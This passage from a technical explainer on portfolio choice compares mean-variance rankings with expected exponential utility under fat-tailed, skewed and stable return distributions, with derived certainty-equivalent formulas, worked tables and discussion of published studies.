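The shortcut fails because it leaves out the fourth power of the distance from the mean, which averages 3s⁴ for a normal lottery and lowers expected utility. Converting expected utility into a sure amount produces a term of the same size with the opposite sign, so the two cancel. *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (2026) derives this cancellation, which relies on constant absolute risk aversion.

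Different utility functions can lead to different choices even when returns are normal. Buccola fitted an exponential and a quadratic function to the same Californian tomato farmer's answers about risk, then used each to calculate how much of the crop the farmer should sell under contracts that pay costs plus a fixed markup. At a price of 1.32 times variable cost, the optimal share of acreage under contract was 13% with the exponential function and 24% with the quadratic. Both functions trade mean against variance, but the quadratic's k changes with expected wealth. The choices coincided only where the functions had the same absolute risk aversion.

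### Laplace returns

The Laplace distribution looks like two exponential curves placed back to back. Its density is

(1/2b) exp(−|x − m|/b)

where b sets the width, and its standard deviation s is b times the square root of 2. A Laplace lottery has about a 0.17% chance of falling more than four standard deviations below its mean, against 0.003% for a normal one.

The Laplace distribution is a reasonable model of daily share returns. In *Portfolio Optimization Rules beyond the Mean-Variance Approach*, Markov and Markov (2023) fitted an asymmetric version to 38 stock indexes from 2002 to 2022 and found clearly non-normal returns at daily, weekly and monthly intervals. Their asymmetry parameter equals 1 for a symmetric distribution. The daily estimates ran from 1.02 to 1.11, and many of the weekly and monthly estimates were further from 1.

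Giller (2024), in *An Analytic Solution for Asset Allocation with a Multivariate Laplace Distribution*, gives the average of exp(−aX) for a Laplace lottery as exp(−am)/(1 − a²b²). In terms of the standard deviation, this means

CE = m + (1/a) ln(1 − a²s²/2)

The formula holds only when a times s is below the square root of 2, about 1.41. As losses get larger, their probability shrinks in proportion to exp(−loss/b), while their harm grows in proportion to exp(a × loss). When a is 1/b or more, the harm grows at least as fast as the probability shrinks, so expected utility is minus infinity and the person refuses the lottery however high its mean.

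The table shows how far the certainty equivalent falls below the mean. This penalty multiplied by a depends only on a times s.

| a × s | a × penalty, normal | a × penalty, Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.134 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 1.2 | 0.720 | 1.273 |
| 1.4 | 0.980 | 3.912 |
| 1.5 | 1.125 | infinite |

The Laplace penalty always rises with s, so the person follows mean-variance dominance, as the location-scale theorem guarantees. The one exception is that two lotteries beyond the limit both have an expected utility of minus infinity, so they tie even if one has the higher mean.

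The score can still get a pair wrong. Take a person with a = 5 and two Laplace lotteries that dominance leaves unranked:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| Standard deviation | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Score with k = 5 | 0 | −0.010 |
| Certainty equivalent | −0.039 | −0.012 |

A has the higher score, but the person prefers B. If the lotteries were normal, the scores would equal the certainty equivalents and the person would prefer A. With these standard deviations, A scores higher if its mean exceeds B's by more than 0.075, but the person prefers A only if the gap exceeds 0.112. The actual gap is 0.085. With a = 2 and k = 2, the thresholds are 0.0316 for the person and 0.030 for the score, so the two rankings would rarely disagree.

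Raising k doesn't solve the problem, because the score subtracts a fixed amount per unit of variance, while the person's penalty per unit changes with the spread. With k = 6 the score ranks B above A, as the person does, but it also ranks a sure zero above a Laplace lottery with mean 0.007 and standard deviation 0.05, which the person values at 0.0007. Matching the person's penalty requires a k of about 5.1 when s is 0.05, 5.3 when it is 0.10 and 6.9 when it is 0.20. For the coin tosses in the previous section, which have thin tails, the matching k fell as the spread grew.

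### How much to invest

The same error affects how much an investor holds. Suppose an investor can split wealth between cash and one risky asset whose mean return exceeds that of cash by m. For normal returns, the best share of wealth to put in the asset is m/(as²). For Laplace returns, Giller's formula becomes

share = [√(1 + 2m²/s²) − 1] / (am)

With a = 5 and s = 0.20, the best shares are:

| Excess mean return, m | Normal | Laplace |
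|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 40% | 37% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 73% |
| 0.60 | 300% | 112% |

The normal share rises with m and has no upper bound, but the Laplace share never exceeds 141%, because with a larger holding, a times the portfolio's standard deviation would go past the limit. Giller concludes that investors who keep using mean-variance optimisation in fat-tailed markets take too much risk.

This conclusion holds for any a, because the ratio of the Laplace share to the normal one depends only on m/s, the asset's excess return per unit of risk, or Sharpe ratio. A less risk-averse investor holds more under either assumption and overshoots by the same proportion.

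An a of 5 is also plausible. In *Optimal Diversification and Leverage in a Utility-Based Portfolio Allocation Approach*, Vladimir Markov sets a from the choice of an investor who would accept a sure $1.07 in place of a gamble that turns $1 into $1.21 with probability 2/3 and into $0.90 with probability 1/3. The normal formula gives a = 3.4, and the exact formula for this two-outcome gamble gives 3.2.

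### Days and years

The cumulants of independent lotteries add, so a total return over 250 independent days has 250 times the daily mean, variance and κ₄. The certainty equivalent and the score also grow 250-fold, so the person's ranking, the score's ranking and any disagreement between them stay the same.

As the number of independent returns in a sum grows, the sum gets closer to normal, but the product of a and the sum's standard deviation also grows, which gives more weight to the tails. These two effects cancel exactly.

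The penalty depends substantially on whether daily or yearly returns are modeled as Laplace. With a = 5 and a daily standard deviation of 0.01, the yearly standard deviation is 0.158. If daily returns are Laplace and independent, the yearly penalty is 0.0625, which matches the mean-variance penalty to four decimal places. If yearly returns are Laplace, the penalty is 0.075. Real returns lie somewhere in between because turbulent days tend to cluster, so fat tails fade more slowly over longer periods than they would if daily returns were independent.

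### Normal against Laplace

The location-scale theorem doesn't cover comparisons between a normal lottery and a Laplace one, and a person with exponential utility can prefer the lottery that is mean-variance dominated. Suppose the two lotteries have the same mean, and the standard deviation is 0.20 for the Laplace lottery and 0.21 for the normal one. The Laplace lottery has mean-variance dominance, but at a = 5 its penalty is 0.139 and the normal lottery's is 0.110, so the person prefers the normal one. The person would still prefer it at any standard deviation below about 0.235.

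A less risk-averse person prefers the Laplace lottery, as mean-variance dominance implies. At a = 1, the penalty is 0.0202 for the Laplace lottery and 0.0221 for the normal one. The order reverses at about a = 3, where a times the standard deviation is about 0.6. Neither lottery second-order dominates the other, because the normal one has the higher variance at the same mean and the Laplace one has the larger average shortfall at very low targets.

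### Mixtures of normals

Both distributions belong to a wider class, the normal mean-variance mixtures. A lottery in this class has the form

X = μ + γZ + σ√Z·N

where N is a standard normal variable and Z is an independent random amount that is never negative. Z can stand for how turbulent the market turns out to be. Once Z is known, X is normal, so the normal result applies, and averaging over Z gives

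CE = μ − (1/a) ln L(aγ − a²σ²/2)

where L(t) is the average of exp(−tZ), the Laplace transform of Z. Rásonyi and Sayit (2025), in *Exponential utility maximization in small/large financial markets*, derive this for portfolios of any number of assets. If Z always equals 1, the formula reduces to the normal one. If γ is zero and Z has an exponential distribution with mean 1, it reduces to the Laplace one. Any other γ makes the lottery skewed.

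Luxenberg and Boyd study markets that switch between a few regimes, with normal returns in each. The person's certainty equivalent equals that of a lottery that pays each regime's score, calculated with k = a, at that regime's probability. For example, suppose the mean is 0.05 in both of two regimes, but the standard deviation is 0.10 with probability 0.9 and 0.40 with probability 0.1. At a = 5, the calm regime has a score of 0.025 and the turbulent one has a score of −0.35. The overall variance is 0.025, so the ordinary score is −0.0125. The certainty equivalent is lower, at −0.063, because someone this risk-averse strongly dislikes a 10% chance of −0.35. As a approaches zero, the certainty equivalent approaches the ordinary score.

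In Luxenberg and Boyd's most extreme example, an asset returns 1 with probability 0.95 and −1 with probability 0.05, and cash returns nothing. For a = 1, an investor maximises the mean-variance score by borrowing to invest 4.74 times their wealth in the asset, but maximises expected utility by investing 1.47 times their wealth. The investor values the smaller position at 0.83 and the larger one at −1.74, which is worse than not investing.

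For some mixtures, the person refuses every risky position. Rásonyi and Sayit let Z be the exponential of a normal variable, with γ equal to zero. The variance is finite, so the score is too, and it may favour a large investment. But expected exponential utility is minus infinity for any a above zero, so the best portfolio is all cash. Student's t distribution, a popular model of fat-tailed returns, gives the same result.

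If losses have a limit, as they may in practice, the certainty equivalent is finite, but its value depends on that limit. For a Laplace lottery with mean 0.10 and standard deviation 0.20, and a person with a = 10, a times the standard deviation is 2. The certainty equivalent is about −0.27 if losses cannot exceed 1, and about −0.57 if they can reach 2. Either limit changes the variance by less than 1%, so the mean-variance score is about −0.10 in both cases.

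## What changes when returns are skewed?

With skewed returns, expected utility can conflict with mean-variance dominance only when the lotteries differ in shape, for example when one has its long tail on the loss side and another is symmetric. If all the lotteries have the same skewed shape, they form a location-scale family, and every risk-averse person still follows dominance. For exponential utility, two skewed distributions have certainty equivalents simple enough to show when dominance fails.

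### Skew-normal and extreme-value lotteries

Adelchi Azzalini introduced the skew-normal distribution in 1985. A skew-normal lottery has the form

X = L + w(d·|N₀| + √(1 − d²)·N₁)

where N₀ and N₁ are independent standard normal variables. L is the location, w is the scale, and d, which lies between −1 and 1, sets the shape. Because |N₀| is never negative, a positive d stretches the right tail and a negative d stretches the left. When d is zero, X is normal with mean L and standard deviation w. Otherwise L and w are not the mean and standard deviation. Blasi, in a thesis on skew-normal portfolios, derives the moments, which come to

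mean = L + 0.798dw

variance = w²(1 − 0.637d²)

The skewness stays below 1 in absolute value and peaks at 0.995 when d = 1, where the density is the right half of a bell curve. It grows slowly with d, reaching only 0.035 at d = 0.5 and 0.5 at about d = 0.91.

The Gumbel distribution is an extreme-value distribution that approximates the largest of many independent draws, such as the highest river level in a year. With location m and scale b, the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−(x − m)/b)). The mean is m + 0.577b, the standard deviation is 1.283b, and the skewness is 1.14 whatever m and b are. The mirrored version, which approximates the smallest of many draws, has a skewness of −1.14.

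The Gumbel is the generalised extreme-value distribution with a shape parameter of zero. Positive values of the parameter give a fatter right tail, and negative values give the distribution an upper limit. The skewness is 0.64 when the parameter is −0.1, 1.91 when it is 0.1, and infinite when it is one third or more. Dominance is reliable between two generalised extreme-value lotteries if they have the same shape parameter and finite variances, but not if their shape parameters differ.

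An investor can also change a lottery's shape by trading. Shorting a right-skewed asset produces a left-skewed lottery, so an investor who can either buy or short one such asset chooses between two shapes.

### Certainty equivalents

For a skew-normal lottery, Blasi's formula for the average of exp(tX), taken at t = −a, gives

CE = L − aw²/2 − (1/a) ln(2Φ(−adw))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. When d is zero, 2Φ(0) is 1, the last term vanishes and the formula reduces to the normal one.

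The Gumbel formula has a short proof. If X is a Gumbel lottery, then T = exp(−(X − m)/b) follows the exponential distribution with mean 1. Since exp(−aX) equals exp(−am) times T to the power ab, its average is exp(−am)Γ(1 + ab), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Therefore

CE = m − (1/a) ln Γ(1 + ab)

The mirrored Gumbel replaces T to the power ab with T to the power −ab, which gives

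CE = m − (1/a) ln Γ(1 − ab)

This is finite only if ab is below 1, that is, if a times the standard deviation is below 1.28. Above that limit, the person refuses the lottery at any mean, as happens with Laplace lotteries when the same product exceeds 1.41. The right-skewed Gumbel has no such limit.

The table gives certainty equivalents for four lotteries with mean 0. The Gumbel lotteries have a standard deviation of 0.20, so b is 0.156.

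| a | Right-skewed Gumbel | Normal, s = 0.20 | Left-skewed Gumbel | Normal, s = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.019 | −0.020 | −0.022 | −0.031 |
| 3 | −0.050 | −0.060 | −0.081 | −0.094 |
| 5 | −0.075 | −0.100 | −0.194 | −0.156 |
| 6 | −0.086 | −0.120 | −0.362 | −0.188 |

The first three lotteries have the same mean-variance score at every k. The person always likes the right-skewed one most and the left-skewed one least, and the differences grow quickly as a increases.

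Skewness accounts for only part of the gap between the left-skewed Gumbel and the normal. At a = 5, the third-cumulant term in the expansion of the certainty equivalent contributes 0.038 of the 0.094 gap. The rest comes from higher cumulants, which reflect the Gumbel's fat left tail. The most left-skewed of the skew-normal lotteries has nearly the same skewness as the Gumbel, −0.995, but its tail is as thin as a normal one. The person values it at −0.139 when its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 0.20. Two lotteries can therefore have the same mean and variance, and nearly the same skewness, yet differ clearly in value. The person is indifferent between the skew-normal lottery and a normal one with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.236, while the equivalent normal lottery for the Gumbel has standard deviation 0.279.

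### When the person prefers the dominated lottery

The left-skewed Gumbel lottery has the same mean as the normal lottery with standard deviation 0.25 and a lower variance, so it dominates in mean-variance terms. A person whose risk aversion a is below about 4 also prefers the Gumbel. A person with a higher a prefers the normal lottery, even though its variance is more than 50% larger.

Dominance can also fail in the other direction, by rejecting a lottery with a long tail of gains. At a = 5, a person values a right-skewed Gumbel lottery with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.23 at −0.095, and a normal lottery with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.20 at −0.100, so they choose the Gumbel despite its higher variance.

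Milder skewness causes smaller failures of the mean-variance ranking. A skew-normal lottery with mean 0, standard deviation 0.20 and skewness −0.5 mean-variance dominates a normal lottery with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.21, but a person with exponential utility and risk aversion a above about 2.8 prefers the normal one. At a = 5, the certainty equivalents are −0.119 for the skew-normal lottery and −0.110 for the normal one. If the normal lottery's standard deviation were 0.22, its certainty equivalent would be −0.121, and the person would prefer the skew-normal lottery, in line with mean-variance dominance.

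Considering only people who like right skewness, as most economists assume people do, doesn't settle the Gumbel example, because everyone with exponential utility likes right skewness and they still disagree about it. The restriction doesn't rank more pairs of symmetric lotteries either. *Efficient frontiers for portfolios under SSD and law-invariant risk measures* (2022) proves that, among normal and other elliptical lotteries, even these weaker kinds of stochastic dominance require a mean at least as high and a variance no higher.

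Some skew-normal pairs are easy for everyone except the mean-variance investor. Gan (2013), in *Portfolio Selection with Skew Normal Asset Returns*, proves that if two skew-normal lotteries have the same L and w, everyone who likes money prefers the one with the larger d. Suppose L is 0 and w is 0.20 for both, with d = 0 in one and d = −0.75 in the other:

| | d = 0 | d = −0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | −0.120 |
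| Standard deviation | 0.200 | 0.160 |

Mean-variance dominance does not rank the pair, because lowering d reduces both the mean and the variance. The mean-variance score ranks the worse lottery higher when k is above 16.7. Most people would use a smaller k, so this failure matters less in practice than the failures with left-skewed returns.

### The price and the value of skewness

If investors dislike left-skewed returns, assets that have them should pay more on average. Gan works out how much more in a market where everyone has exponential utility and asset returns are jointly skew-normal, which means that a single random factor, |N₀|, causes the skewness of every asset. Write Cᵢ for asset i's exposure to that factor, which for a single asset is d times w. Asset i's expected return above the riskless rate is then

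a × (covariance of asset i with the market) + g·Cᵢ

where a is the market's risk aversion. The first term is the usual mean-variance result. The second is the skewness premium, and g depends only on a and on the market's own exposure, C_M:

g = (2/π)aC_M + √(2/π) − φ(aC_M)/Φ(−aC_M)

Here φ is the standard normal density. Gan proves that g is negative unless C_M is zero. An asset therefore earns less than its covariance alone would justify if its exposure is positive, and more if its exposure is negative. The premium grows with risk aversion.

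For a market with a standard deviation of 0.16 and a skewness of −0.5, the formula with a = 2.83 gives an expected excess return of 8.1 percentage points. Variance accounts for 7.2 of them and skewness for 0.9.

Gan then asks how much an investor would gain by taking skewness into account. He uses monthly returns on 12 US share positions from 1963 to 1997 and returns on 30 US industry portfolios from 1980 to 2012. Statistical tests firmly reject normality in the industry returns at daily, weekly and monthly intervals. He fits a skew-normal distribution and compares the portfolio that maximises the certainty equivalent under that distribution with the one that maximises the mean-variance score. He values both portfolios with the skew-normal formula.

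An investor with risk aversion a = 2.83 would put everything in the market if the only choices were cash and the whole market. With no limit on borrowing, this investor gains 0.0023% a year on the 12 positions and 0.24% a year on the industry portfolios by accounting for skewness.

Gan also tries a = 0.00005, and the gains rise to 249% and 6,670% a year. These figures should carry little weight because the investor earns them by borrowing about 122,000 and 91,000 times their own wealth. The value of a also appears to be in the wrong units, since it comes from studies that measure risk aversion per dollar, while Gan applies it to returns. For a person with $100,000, a risk aversion of 0.00005 per dollar corresponds to a = 5 on returns.

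When Gan adds margin rules, which limit borrowing, the largest gains are 0.69% a year on the 12 positions and 0.95% on the industries, both with the loosest limit and near-zero risk aversion. An investor that close to risk neutral ranks portfolios almost entirely by their means, so these gains can hardly come from managing skewness and more likely reflect different estimates of mean returns. The portfolios can still differ a great deal. In the 0.69% case, the mean-variance investor puts 117% of wealth into a bet on small companies and 24% against companies that are cheap relative to their accounting value. The other investor puts 9% into the small-company bet and 175% into cheap companies.

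The evidence for small gains at ordinary risk aversion is fairly good for large, liquid share markets, and Gan reports that the gains stay negligible out of sample once margin rules apply. But he assumes that true returns are skew-normal, with tails no fatter than a normal distribution's. The comparison of the skew-normal and Gumbel lotteries suggests that this assumption removes much of what a risk-averse person fears. Gan also warns that the result may not hold for investors who borrow unusually heavily or have a narrow choice of assets, such as property investors. Hedge funds could be another exception. Blasi fits normal and skew-normal distributions to 12 hedge-fund indexes, and the skew-normal fits far better, with a test statistic of 88 against a 5% critical value of 21.

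### Can skewed returns justify mean-variance analysis?

A portfolio of jointly skew-normal assets is also skew-normal, and its exposure Cᵢ is the weighted average of its assets' exposures. Portfolios range from nearly normal to clearly skewed as their exposure increases. Because their return distributions differ in shape, the location-scale theorem does not cover them.

In *Justifying Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection when Asset Returns Are Skewed*, Schuhmacher, Kohrs and Auer (2021) prove that, when investors can also hold a riskless asset, the mean and variance determine the whole distribution of every portfolio's return if and only if asset returns follow a particular skew-elliptical family of distributions, which is wider than the elliptical class. They conclude that skewed returns are no reason to reject mean-variance analysis.

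The law is a version of the skewed-factor case described earlier. Each asset's excess return over the riskless rate is its expected excess return multiplied by a common random factor F, plus elliptical noise. F has mean 1 and can be skewed in any way. For a portfolio with expected excess return e, the excess return is

eF + noise

The mean therefore fixes the exposure to F, and the variance fixes the amount of noise.

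The law is a strong restriction on markets. An asset's exposure to the skewed factor must be proportional to its expected excess return, so two assets with the same expected return must have the same exposure. Schuhmacher and colleagues report that the data do not reject the law for typical portfolios of shares or for popular alternative investments. That support is weaker than it sounds because expected returns are hard to measure. With a standard deviation of 0.20 a year, 50 years of data leave a standard error of about 0.03 on the mean, so even large departures from proportionality could go undetected. A follow-up article, *Rehabilitating Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection* (2023), says that the result "irrefutably corrects" the belief that mean-variance analysis needs normal or symmetric returns.

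Samartzis and Pittis (2022), in *On The Equivalence Of The Mean Variance Criterion And Stochastic Dominance Criteria*, argue that even when the mean and variance determine a distribution, they do not determine which distribution people prefer. In their simulated pairs of skew-normal lotteries, the mean-variance ranking did not match the choices of some risk-averse people.

They are logically right, as the earlier two-parameter family with outcomes m + s³ and m − 1/s shows. But the distribution of Schuhmacher and colleagues has more structure than that family, and part of the mean-variance ranking still holds.

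Two portfolios with the same mean have the same exposure to F, so any difference in their variances comes from noise. The noise is symmetric around zero whatever value F takes, and adding more of it makes every risk-averse investor worse off. When means are equal, all risk-averse investors therefore prefer the portfolio with less variance.

The ranking fails when the means differ. Suppose F is a left-skewed Gumbel variable and a person has a = 5. Portfolio P has no noise, while Q has less exposure to F and some noise:

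| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Mean excess return | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation from F | 0.20 | 0.167 |
| Standard deviation from noise | 0 | 0.128 |
| Total standard deviation | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Certainty equivalent | −0.134 | −0.103 |

P has the higher mean and the lower variance, but the person prefers Q. Raising the mean requires taking on more of the factor's long left tail, and the extra 0.01 of return doesn't make up for it.

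The same is true of the Beta family. *A lattice approach to the Beta distribution induced by stochastic dominance* finds that when two Beta lotteries have equal means, variance alone determines which is riskier, and skewness is irrelevant to a risk-averse person. For example, every risk-averse person prefers a uniform payoff between 0 and 1 (variance 0.083) to the U-shaped arcsine distribution on the same interval (variance 0.125). When the means differ, as in the Beta lotteries with means of 0.35 and 0.92, risk-averse people can disagree about which they prefer.

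The two sides largely address different questions. Samartzis and Pittis ask whether dominance ranks every pair as risk-averse people do, and it does not. A portfolio investor mainly wants to find the best choice, and the result of Schuhmacher and colleagues helps with that. For any given mean, the portfolio with the least noise is best, and it also has the least variance. Every risk-averse person's best portfolio therefore lies on the mean-variance frontier, the set of portfolios with the lowest variance for each mean. With a riskless asset, this frontier consists of mixtures of cash and a single risky fund.

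In the example, a person who can also hold cash would not put everything in P or Q. Putting about a quarter of their wealth in P and the rest in cash is worth 0.008 to them, more than P, Q or cash alone. This mix is still on the frontier.

However, mean-variance analysis does not determine how much of the fund the investor should hold. Suppose the fund has a mean excess return of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.20. At a = 5, maximising the score with k = a puts 40% of wealth in the fund. Expected utility is highest at 32% if the fund's return follows a left-skewed Gumbel distribution and at 51% if it follows a right-skewed one.

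### How many funds do investors need?

When exposure to the skewed factor isn't proportional to expected return, one risky fund is no longer enough for everyone, because investors differ in whether they will accept a lower mean for a better exposure. Yusif Simaan showed in 1993 that if returns consist of a skewed factor plus independent elliptical noise, three funds are enough for all risk-averse investors: the riskless asset, the fund with the highest mean for its variance, and the fund with the highest exposure to the skewed factor for its variance. Gan showed that jointly skew-normal returns are a special case.

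Mencía and Sentana (2008), in *Multivariate location-scale mixtures of normals and mean-variance-skewness portfolio allocation*, reach a similar result for the normal mean-variance mixtures described earlier, in which a random variable Z sets how turbulent the market is. A portfolio's mean, variance and skewness determine its return distribution, and every portfolio with one of the best combinations of these can be built from the same three funds.

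People with exponential utility need only two funds whatever the distribution, because halving their risk aversion a doubles the amount they hold of the same risky portfolio. Gan notes that for skew-normal returns, the conditions for the best portfolio have no closed-form solution. *Analytic solution to the portfolio optimization problem in a mean-variance-skewness model* (2020) later gave an explicit solution.

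Simaan's requirement that the noise be independent of the skewed factor is restrictive. Markets tend to be more volatile in crashes, so the noise is often largest when the factor is at its worst. Gan pointed out that the requirement excludes skewed versions of every elliptical distribution except the normal, at least those built in the standard way, because the size of the noise in these versions depends on the factor.

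*Weighted selection from elliptical distributions* removes this restriction. It models excess returns as the sum of a nonrandom part, any number q of skewed factors, and noise R·A·U, where U is a random direction as before. Only U has to be independent of everything else, so the length R can depend on the factors in any way.

A portfolio's distribution depends on its sure return, its exposure to each factor and the size of its noise. Among portfolios with the same exposures and noise, the one with the highest sure return has the same distribution as any other, shifted up by a fixed amount, so every investor who prefers more money to less prefers it. With q skewed factors, these preferred portfolios are all mixtures of q + 2 funds, including the riskless asset. With one skewed factor, they are mixtures of Simaan's three funds.

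The argument requires only that people prefer more money to less, so it applies even to those who are not risk averse, such as a fund manager who cares only about the chance of beating a target. It also covers normal mean-variance mixtures, where Z is the skewed factor and √Z scales the noise.

For these mixtures, Abudurexiti, Bayraktar and colleagues (2026) state in *Two-fund separation under hyperbolically distributed returns and concave utility functions* that everyone in a broad class of risk-averse people holds the same risky fund, even when returns are skewed. They also give an explicit formula for the fund. This would be much more convenient than three funds, but the class cannot include both exponential and quadratic utility.

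Suppose Z is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chances, and two assets have excess returns of

0.5 + √Z·N₁ and 0.5Z + √Z·N₂

Two uncorrelated assets each have a mean return of 0.5. Their variances are 1 and 1.0625, and only the second asset is skewed, to the right. A person with quadratic utility considers only mean and variance, so they hold 6% less of the second asset than of the first. A person with exponential utility holds equal amounts of both, whatever their risk aversion a, because the second asset's right skewness exactly offsets its extra variance.

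## What happens under stable distributions with infinite variance?

A mean-variance ranking needs a finite variance, and among the stable distributions only the normal has one. For the others, expected exponential utility is usually minus infinity. Economists who model returns with these distributions usually rank by the mean and a different measure of spread instead.

### Stable distributions and the case for using them

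A distribution is stable if a sum of independent draws from it has the same distribution as a single draw, apart from a shift and a stretch. Four numbers describe it:

- The tail index t is above 0 and at most 2. A smaller t means fatter tails.
- The skewness parameter β runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for a symmetric distribution. It is not the skewness used so far, which requires a finite variance.
- The scale c measures spread.
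- The location m is the mean whenever t is above 1.

When the stability index t is 2, the distribution is normal with variance 2c², where c is the scale, and the skewness parameter β has no effect. *Stable distributions* (Janson, 2011) gives the scale of a sum of n independent draws as n^(1/t) times the scale of one draw. If daily returns are independent with t = 1.5, the scale of a 250-day return is about 40 times the daily scale, compared with 16 times for normal returns.

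When t is below 2, the chance of a very large loss x is roughly proportional to (1 − β)(c/x)^t, and the chance of an equally large gain is roughly proportional to (1 + β)(c/x)^t. A symmetric lottery with t = 1.5 has about a 0.7% chance of falling more than 10 times its scale c below its mean, compared with less than one in a trillion for a normal lottery of the same scale.

The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot and the economist Eugene Fama proposed stable distributions for asset prices in the 1960s, after finding far more extreme returns than a normal distribution would produce. The proposal also had a theoretical basis, because a suitably rescaled sum of many independent shocks can converge only to a stable distribution, which need not be normal if the shocks have infinite variance.

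The evidence on whether asset returns have infinite variance is mixed. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, report that return data typically show a finite mean and an infinite fourth or fifth moment (the average of the fourth or fifth power of the return). That pattern fits both stable distributions with t between 1 and 2 and fat-tailed distributions with finite variance. They add that Mandelbrot gave many examples of infinite variance. An estimate of t below 2 does not establish that the variance is infinite, because the fit depends mostly on the middle of the data, not the far tails.

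Infinite variance is more plausible elsewhere. *Measuring productivity dispersion* (2019) tested value added per worker at firms in five large European economies and could not reject infinite variance in any of them. Chen and Wang cite tail index estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber attacks, which imply that even the mean is infinite.

### What happens to the two rankings

For a stable lottery with t below 2, the average of |X|^p is finite only if p is below t, so the variance (p = 2) is infinite. If t is 1 or less, the mean is infinite or does not exist.

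Every such lottery therefore has a mean-variance score of minus infinity for any positive k, so they all tie and rank below any sure amount. Comparing their variances does not rank them either, since all are infinite.

Expected exponential utility fails for a different reason, which is that the chance of a large loss shrinks only as a power of its size, while the resulting loss of utility grows exponentially. Janson proves that the average of exp(−aX) is finite only if β = 1, when the lottery is fully skewed to the right. For any other β, a person with exponential utility refuses the lottery however high its mean and however small their risk aversion a.

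Mean-variance and expected utility both rank a sure amount above a symmetric stable lottery with infinite variance, but only because both assign the lottery a value of minus infinity. We can't infer from this how they would rank two such lotteries.

### Lotteries fully skewed to the right

With β = 1, the fat tail is entirely on the side of gains, and the certainty equivalent is finite. For t between 1 and 2, it follows from the characteristic function, which is the average of exp(iθX), where i is the square root of −1. For θ above 0, its logarithm is

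−c^t θ^t (1 − i tan(πt/2)) + imθ

Since 1 − i tan(πt/2) equals exp(−iπt/2)/cos(πt/2), this can be written as

−c^t (−iθ)^t / cos(πt/2) + imθ

Replacing −iθ with a turns exp(iθX) into exp(−aX). Janson shows that this step is legitimate when β = 1. Between t = 1 and t = 2 the cosine is negative, so

ln E[exp(−aX)] = a^t c^t / |cos(πt/2)| − am

and dividing by −a gives

CE = m − a^(t−1) c^t / |cos(πt/2)|

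At t = 2 the cosine is −1, so the formula becomes m − ac². Because the variance is 2c², this equals m − (a/2) × variance, the result for normally distributed returns.

The table shows the penalty (the mean minus the certainty equivalent) for a = 5 and c = 0.10.

| Tail index t | Chance of a return below the mean | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.050 |
| 1.8 | 56% | 0.060 |
| 1.5 | 67% | 0.100 |
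| 1.2 | 83% | 0.282 |

The variance is infinite only because of the gains, so the penalty stays moderate. The penalty grows as t falls because rare, enormous gains then account for more of the mean, and the typical return lies further below it.

Large losses are rarer than under a normal distribution. At t = 1.5, the probability of a loss of size x falls roughly like exp(−constant × x³), compared with exp(−constant × x²) for the normal. But *Extrapolation of Stationary Random Fields* (2013) notes that these distributions can still take any real value when t is at least 1. A loss can therefore exceed the investor's whole wealth, and power utility is not defined for negative wealth.

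A person with exponential utility ranks fully right-skewed lotteries with the same t exactly by the mean minus a constant times c^t, where c is the scale. Using c² instead would misrank some pairs. With a = 5 and t = 1.5, suppose lottery A has mean 0.12 and scale 0.10, while B has mean 0.05 and scale 0.05. The person values A at 0.020 and B at 0.015, so she prefers A. Subtracting 10c² from the mean also gives 0.020 for A, but it gives 0.025 for B and so ranks B first.

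The best holding also responds more sharply to expected return. If the asset's scale is 0.10 and its mean exceeds the return on cash by 0.08, this person invests 28% of their wealth in it. If the excess is 0.16, they invest 114%, four times as much, whereas with normal returns the holding would double. They would never short the asset, however low its expected return, because shorting would turn the long tail of gains into a long tail of losses.

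If t is below 1, a fully right-skewed lottery never pays less than m and has an infinite mean. Its certainty equivalent for a risk-averse person is still finite and equals m + a^(t−1) c^t / cos(πt/2). At t = 0.5, with c = 1 and a = 1, it is m + 1.41.

### What a simulation measures

Any finite set of draws has a finite variance, so a computer will produce a mean-variance ranking of stable lotteries without raising an error. The ranking depends on the number of draws, N.

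The largest draw grows roughly as N^(1/t), and the few largest draws dominate the sum of squares, so that sum grows as N^(2/t). Dividing by N gives a sample variance that grows as N^(2/t − 1). At t = 1.5 this is the cube root of N, so the sample variance from a million draws is about ten times that from a thousand. The ratio is about two at t = 1.8 and about a hundred at t = 1.2.

The sample variance also does not converge to a finite value as the sample grows. *Anomalous jumping in a double-well potential* explains that it approximately follows a stable distribution with half the original index. For t = 1.5 that index is 0.75, so the sample variance has an infinite mean. On average, the largest draw accounts for at least a quarter of it, however many draws there are.

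More draws therefore do not make the ranking more reliable. Suppose two lotteries have t = 1.5 and one has twice the scale of the other. In large independent samples, the lottery with the smaller scale has the larger sample variance about 14% of the time. If the scales differ by a factor of only 1.25, this happens about 34% of the time. These percentages are the same for ten thousand draws as for ten million.

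The growing variance also makes differences between means matter less to the ranking. For a symmetric lottery with t = 1.5 and c = 0.10, the largest of a thousand draws typically adds about 0.03 to the sample variance, which lowers the score by about 0.07 when k = 5. The largest of a million draws adds about 0.29 and lowers the score by about 0.7. A difference of 0.05 between two means may therefore decide the ranking in the smaller simulation but will hardly matter in the larger one.

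The same problem is worse for expected exponential utility. For that lottery, with a mean of zero and a = 5, the worst of a thousand draws is typically a loss of 3.4, and the certainty equivalent calculated from the sample is about −2. With a million draws, the worst loss is about 341, and it almost entirely determines the calculated certainty equivalent of about −339.

When a simulation draws returns from stable distributions with infinite variance, the rate of agreement between mean-variance and expected-utility rankings mostly reflects whether the lottery with the largest move in either direction also had the worst loss. The rate depends as much on the sample size and the random draws as on the two methods. Some published simulations use stable distributions, and their agreement rates are hard to interpret without the tail index and the number of draws.

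### Ranking by mean and scale

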